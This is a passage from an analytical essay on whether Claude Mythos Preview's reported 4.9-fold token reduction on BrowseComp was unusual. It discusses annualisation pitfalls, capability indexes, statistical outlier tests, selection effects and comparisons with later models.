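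Compaction could also affect the comparison. If the totals count each token once, a typical run of 1.11 million tokens would fill a 50,000-token window about 22 times and require a summary each time, while a run of 226,000 tokens would fill a 200,000-token window about once. But if the totals count the conversation again at every step, the larger window would have made Mythos Preview reread more, and its real saving would be more than 4.9-fold. Anthropic's description of the test doesn't make clear which way it counted.

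Some answers to BrowseComp questions have leaked onto the web and probably into Mythos Preview's training data. To see how many the model might have memorised, Anthropic ran it without thinking or tools, and it scored 24.0%. Some of those answers came after long and genuine deduction, so Anthropic thinks the score from short responses alone, 15.1%, is a better upper limit on memorisation. If Mythos Preview recalled 15.1% of the answers using hardly any tokens, it averaged about 266,000 tokens on each remaining question. The factor would then be 4.2, assuming Opus 4.6 used about as many tokens on the recalled questions as on the others. Memorisation could therefore explain only a modest part of the jump.

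Humanity's Last Exam allows a better comparison, because Anthropic ran both models on it with the same settings, which were web search, thinking on, maximum effort, compaction at 50,000 tokens and a limit of 3 million tokens. Mythos Preview scored 64.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.1%, but token counts are not available. The average tokens for each run would show whether the saving on BrowseComp holds when the settings match.

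### What happens when the jump becomes an annual rate

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days later. The usual way to turn a factor R over d days into an annual rate is

annual factor = R^(365/d)

For Mythos Preview this gives

4.9^(365/61) ≈ 13,000

Under the formula, a question that took 226,000 tokens in April 2026 would take about 17 a year later, barely enough to write a search query. That would require six jumps of the same size in a row, and only one had happened.

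The result is also very sensitive to the dates. With the same token counts, the annual factor would be about 590 if Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 30 days later, or over 130 million if it had instead released Opus 4.6 30 days later.

The announcement date of Mythos Preview is an unusually poor guide to progress because Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. Ånestrand (2026) points out in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Anthropic may have announced the model at an earlier stage of development than usual, since it had less need to finish testing and safeguards for a public release. If so, a normal release would have come later and the annual figure would be far lower.

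A factor measured from one release should be reported per release rather than per year. An annual rate is meaningful only when it covers several releases, because a few weeks' difference in release dates then has little effect on it.

### Three readings of the jump

Ånestrand concludes that Mythos Preview's jump is "likely to be an outlier", but still expects AI development to stay faster than it was before. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, is more sceptical and finds that the model was only a month or two ahead of the trend among all developers. Both discuss the model's capabilities rather than how many tokens it needs, so applying their conclusions to the factor of 4.9 requires a further inference.

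According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mythos Preview is above the trend because it is a larger model and can use its extra size. Ånestrand also takes this possibility seriously, citing leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier above Opus, and puts the chance of that at 85%. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations to train it. Ånestrand notes that this is roughly in line with the long-run trend for leading models, but may still have been a big increase for Anthropic.

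If this reading is right, the factor of 4.9 has the same flaw as the 4.2 for Opus 4.5, because it also compares a larger model with a smaller one. These are Anthropic's two largest published factors, and in that case such a saving could recur only with another move to a larger size.

A large jump may be the start of faster progress, though more people have examined this reading than defended it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd asks whether Mythos Preview breaks the trend that began in 2024, but thinks AI has probably not made researchers productive enough to speed up progress greatly. Anthropic found that its models' capabilities had risen faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, but says it does not know whether this will continue. After interviewing the people involved, it attributes the gains it can identify to human research, but keeps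 the details secret.

Ånestrand worked out what continued progress at this pace would mean, but warned against much confidence in the result. One step converted the jump into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Starting from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, this gave 87 hours for Mythos Preview. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is entirely below the extrapolated value. The final model may have been better, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so METR's estimate doesn't conclusively refute the extrapolation. But the mismatch is a reason to distrust extrapolations from a single jump, even over a period that has already passed.

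### What the capability indexes add

Most of the argument over Mythos Preview concerns indexes that combine many benchmark scores. These indexes can help decide whether Mythos Preview was an unusual model, but they don't measure tokens, so they can't show whether a 4.9-fold token reduction was unusual.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index uses a statistical model to place AI models and benchmarks on one scale, where an AI model gets a higher position for succeeding on benchmarks that are hard for other models. For each AI model, the trend uses only the effort setting with the highest score, however many tokens it took. A new model that matched its predecessor's score with a fifth of the tokens would therefore not change the trend.

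In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

This best fits the explanation that the jump came from a larger model. One might expect better methods at Anthropic to have improved Opus 4.7 too, whereas extra size would improve only the larger model. But the two models came only nine days apart, and Ånestrand suggests that Mythos Preview came too late to speed up work on Opus 4.7. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration that was just beginning.

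Anthropic also compared the slope of its trend before and after a breakpoint. Progress was 1.86 times as fast after the breakpoint if it is set at Opus 4.5, and about 4.3 times as fast if it is set at Opus 4.6. Moving the breakpoint one release later more than doubles the apparent acceleration because the later slope then depends almost entirely on one model and 61 days. The annual token rate has a more severe version of this problem. Mythos Preview's position is also uncertain, since few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely.

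The writer Ramez Naam objected that Mythos Preview looks less impressive on Epoch AI's public scale than on Anthropic's. According to Ånestrand, Naam used Claude Opus to convert the scores. Ånestrand didn't verify the analysis, but noticed that one older model's score in Naam's chart differed from the public figure, though most of the other scores matched.

*How good is Mythos?* supports the objection with a more detailed calculation. It estimates Mythos Preview's public score using Epoch AI's published code and the benchmarks Anthropic reported. The estimate is 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed programming benchmark with a better one and adding others that Epoch AI leaves out puts the model two months ahead, with a range from 0.3 to 4.5 months.

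The main reason for the gap is that Anthropic's trend includes only Anthropic's models. A developer can jump far above its own trend by catching up with a competitor. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and Mythos Preview scored 97.6%. Mythos Preview therefore beat Opus 4.6 by 55 points but GPT-5.4 by only 2.4. The same could be true of token use: if another developer's model already answered BrowseComp questions with 300,000 tokens, the 4.9 would mostly reflect Anthropic catching up.

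Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a clearer jump in hacking. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

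Weeks earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend in hacking. Epoch AI has two good explanations for such low estimates. Some testers had used an early version of the model, which was much weaker than the one partners received in April. Several of the first available benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so a much better model could gain only a few points. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym, where the model was exactly on trend, as its strongest evidence against a large jump, but Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated. Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing for this kind of hacking because the newer tests are harder. The evidence on finding unknown weaknesses is less clear because companies sharply increased their spending on the search just as they got access to the model.

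Mythos Preview was therefore probably well ahead of the trend in one field and modestly ahead in general. Neither result can be used to infer how many fewer tokens it needed to match its predecessor's score. Opus 4.7, for example, was on trend in Anthropic's index, yet it used 3.8 times fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 on OckBench at nearly the same score. The index would not have reflected that reduction even if none of it came from changed default settings.

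### A test for an unusual jump

To tell whether a token reduction is unusual, a tester needs a series of earlier reductions to compare it with. These should all come from the same benchmark and model family, and be measured with the same harness, target score and method of counting tokens.

The next step is to take the logarithm of each factor. Reductions multiply, so the step from a factor of 2 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, and logarithms make those steps equal. A factor of 0.5, which means the new model needs twice as many tokens, has the same logarithm as a factor of 2 but with a minus sign.

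The tester then calculates the mean m and the standard deviation s of the earlier logarithms. If there are n of them and they vary roughly in a bell curve, 95% of new jumps should fall within

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the true spread from only a few jumps. It is 2.8 for five earlier jumps and 12.7 for two.

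Suppose the last five releases in a model family cut the tokens needed to match the previous model's score on a benchmark by factors of 1.2, 1.6, 1.1, 1.9 and 1.4. The base-10 logarithms of these factors have a mean of 0.15, which corresponds to a factor of 1.4, and a standard deviation of 0.095. The upper limit of the 95% prediction interval is then about 0.44, a factor of 2.8, and a new factor of 4.9 would be far above it. With only the first two factors, the upper limit would be a factor of about 33, and 4.9 would be well within the interval. Three releases give only two factors, which is too few for almost any conclusion.

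Releases come at irregular intervals, so the tester should also check whether longer gaps between releases tend to come with larger factors. If they do, a large jump after a short gap is more surprising than the same jump after a year. If gap length doesn't matter, dividing by the number of days would only add noise.

An "outlier" can be a measurement error or a real gain that won't be repeated. These have different consequences for later models, so knowing that a jump is unusual isn't enough to predict what will happen next. The table shows the total reduction in tokens, including the unusual release, assuming that an ordinary release cuts tokens by a factor of 1.4 and the unusual one by a measured factor of 4.9.

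| What the 4.9 was | Total after one more release | Total after three more releases |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement error | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| A real gain that happens once | 6.9 | 13 |
| The new normal | 24 | 580 |

If the large jump is the new normal, the reduction after one more release should be more than three times what it would be if the jump were a one-time gain. One good measurement of the next model against the same target score could therefore tell the two apart. Distinguishing a one-time gain from an error is just as easy, because the tester can rerun the two original models.

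### Why the largest published jump tends to be too high

People discuss the 4.9 figure because it is the largest, so it is subject to the same selection effect as the best of ten benchmark results. The system card describes fifteen capability tests for Mythos Preview but gives a token reduction for only one, BrowseComp. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, since BrowseComp left little room for higher scores and the token reduction was the most interesting result left to report. Still, the reductions on the other fourteen tests were probably smaller on average.

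A forecaster can correct for this by moving the measured logarithm towards the family's average. The best estimate of the true value is

m + w × (measured logarithm − m)

where w is the share of the variation between releases that is real and not measurement error. With the invented family above and w = 0.5, the estimate for a measured 4.9 is 0.42, or a factor of 2.6. The correction would be too strong if developers occasionally make a real leap, for instance by moving to a larger model, because a bell curve makes very large true jumps look almost impossible. It suits a jump with no known cause better than one with a good explanation.

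### Why published factors cannot be multiplied

The factors from Anthropic's successive announcements cannot meaningfully be multiplied to build a longer trend. The product would be 4.2 × 4.9, or about 21, from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview, but one factor is based on output tokens for fixing software and the other on total tokens for web searches. The product also omits the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

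Even when every model takes the same test, multiplying the token reductions from successive comparisons can give the wrong total if the target score changes between them. An invented example with three successive models shows how large the error can be.

| Model | Tokens to reach 60% | Tokens to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | never reached |
| B | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| C | 40,000 | 160,000 |

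The developer compares B with A at 60%, A's best score, and announces that B needs fewer tokens by a factor of 3. It later compares C with B at 70%, B's best score, and announces a factor of 5. Multiplying the two factors gives 15. But at 60%, A needs 300,000 tokens and C needs 40,000, so the factor measured directly between them is 7.5.

The error comes from model B. Going from 60% to 70% takes B eight times as many tokens, while it takes C only four times as many, and the product is too large by the ratio of the two:

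(800,000 / 100,000) / (160,000 / 40,000) = 2

The product of the announced factors is too high whenever the middle model's curve is flatter than the newest model's between the two targets. This is likely when the second target is the middle model's best score, because that score may lie on its plateau. Each further release adds another error, usually in the same direction, so the product of ten announced factors could be too high by a factor of hundreds. Using one target for the whole series avoids this, but the target must be low enough for the oldest model to reach, and the tasks may then be trivial for the newest models.

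### Applying the test to releases before and after Mythos Preview

Too little data has been published to run the full test. On BrowseComp, the 4.9 is the only published token factor for Anthropic's models, so there are no ordinary jumps to compare it with. The controlled study by McFadyen and colleagues implies factors of about 1.1 to 1.6 per release on the benchmarks with a clear saving, but these are averages over several releases, so they don't show how much the factor varies from one release to the next, which the test requires.

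The step before Mythos Preview may have been just as large. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 20 percentage points higher on BrowseComp than Opus 4.5 at the same average number of tokens. This is a vertical gap, but the slope of a score curve can convert it into a rough token factor. If Opus 4.6's curve rose by 25 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, about the rate AISI seems to have found on two programming benchmarks, then the factor was

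10^(20/25) ≈ 6.3

With a steeper curve of 40 points per tenfold increase, the estimate would be 3.2. The true slope over that range could be outside these values, and curves are often steeper at lower scores. But the estimate casts doubt on whether 4.9 was exceptional for this benchmark. Anthropic's models may simply have been improving quickly at web search in early 2026. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 belong to the same line, so a new size tier wouldn't explain the step between them.

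AISI's data on hacking challenges suggest that 4.9-fold reductions were not common elsewhere. In a regression over ten models, ending with Mythos Preview, output tokens fell by a factor of only about 4 over a whole year. The comparison is loose, because the regression would dilute a sudden drop in the last model and counts only output tokens.

The BrowseComp series stops after Mythos Preview. The website Tabbit, which collected figures from Anthropic's release, lists Opus 4.7 at 79.3%, below Opus 4.6's 83.7%, so the next factor can't be calculated at that target. A tester could lower the target to 79% and run both models again, but would have to correct for Opus 4.7's new tokenizer. Opus 4.7 wasn't weaker in general, since Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) puts it at 57 on the Intelligence Index, 4 points above Opus 4.6.

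Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 concludes that this model is also no more capable than Mythos Preview. The unconfirmed factors of about 1.5 for Opus 4.8 and 1.2 for Opus 5 would be ordinary in the invented family above.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is the most informative later model because it succeeds Mythos Preview in the same line. If faster progress had begun, Mythos 5 should have shown another large jump. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, it scored 36.7%, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as writing attacks. The large gap between tiers and the small step within one favour the view that the earlier jump came from a larger model. This evidence is again about scores, and no published figure shows how many tokens Mythos 5 needs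 to match Mythos Preview.

Among other developers' models, GPT-6 Astra comes closest to repeating the jump, with a factor of at least 3 on coding tasks. Its higher price per token would be consistent with another move to a larger model. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a factor of at least 1.3. A large jump followed by a small one is consistent with a one-time gain, but both factors are lower bounds and come from different tests, so they can't establish that token savings returned to normal.

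No model released after Mythos Preview has a published token reduction as large as 4.9-fold relative to its predecessor. Most releases didn't include a figure for how many fewer tokens the model needed to match its predecessor's score, so a similar jump could have gone unreported.
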